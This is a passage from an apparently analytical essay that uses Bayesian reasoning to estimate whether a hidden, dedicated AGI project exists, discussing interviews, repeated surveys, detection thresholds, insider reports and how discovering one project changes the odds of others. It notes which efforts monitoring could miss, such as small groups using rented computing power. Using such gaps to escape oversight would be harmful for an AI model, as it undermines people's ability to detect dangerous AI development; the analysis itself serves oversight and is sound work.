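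This matters when governments decide what to fund. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware for verifying the US–China agreement in *AI 2040* would cost a few billion dollars, and such a system would mainly reveal computing power rather than aims.

Interviews with founders, staff and former staff would be far cheaper. Suppose the estimated probability that a hidden, funded company exists is 6.6% after earlier searches, and that interviews would expose half of the projects those searches missed. If the interviewers found nothing, the estimate would fall to 3.4%. If founders who had fooled everyone else usually fooled the interviewers too, and interviews exposed only one in ten of the missed projects, it would fall only to 6.0%. Talking to people who had turned down jobs at the company would be a better test than talking to the founder again.

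Polio surveillance shows how much better monitoring can strengthen the evidence from silence. Australian doctors reported about as many paralysed children as expected, but obtained adequate stool samples from only 29% of them. Watkins and colleagues calculated that meeting the World Health Organization's targets, including samples from 80%, would raise the monthly chance of detecting polio, if it was present, from 8% to 24%. A year without a detected case would then have raised confidence in polio's absence from 50% to 95%, compared with 72% under existing practice. A similar improvement for AGI might be to repeat the 2020 survey every year, include companies that work only on deep learning, and record which ones refuse to answer.

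Searchers should also report how large a project they could have missed. The American National Academies do this for nuclear weapons, estimating the largest undeclared stockpile or production effort that might escape detection. For AGI, reporting that no unexplained site above 100,000 H100-equivalents exists would be more useful than reporting that nobody has found anything, because readers could see that small groups and rented computing power remain unexamined.

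### What should raise the estimate

A detailed report from an insider should raise the estimate considerably. If such a report would appear in 5% of worlds with a project, and in 1% of worlds without one because somebody invented it or misunderstood something, the likelihood ratio is 5 and an estimate of 3.9% rises to 17%. A second report from an unconnected person would raise it to about 50%. If both people had heard the story from the same source, the second report would add almost nothing.

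The prior probability that a particular company is a dedicated project is much lower than the probability that one exists somewhere. Most companies that neglect safety do so because they are in a hurry. Suppose that a company whose founder has praised human extinction disbands its safety team, and that this is ten times as likely if the company is a dedicated project. If the prior for any one company is one in 1,000, this raises the probability to only about 1%.

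An unexplained data centre should hardly change the estimate, because nearly all such data centres have ordinary owners. Cheaper training and the release of an AGI's weights should raise the yearly chance that a new project starts, so past silence loses its value as evidence sooner, though neither is a sign that a project already exists.

Discovering a real dedicated project would be the strongest evidence that others are hidden. In the Poisson model with an exponential prior of mean 1, if k projects are known and each project has a probability d of being detected, the probability that none is hidden is [(1 + d) / 2]^(k + 1). A first discovery lowers this probability from 55% to 30% if d is 0.1, and from 90% to 81% if d is 0.8. With a more realistic prior probability of 5% that any project exists, and a d of 0.23, a first discovery would raise the chance of a hidden project from 3.8% to 7.5%.

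How long the project had been running would matter too. If it had operated for eight years before anyone understood its purpose, people would have to conclude they had overestimated d. Lowering d from 0.23 to 0.1 would raise the chance that another project was still hidden from 7.5% to 8.8%.
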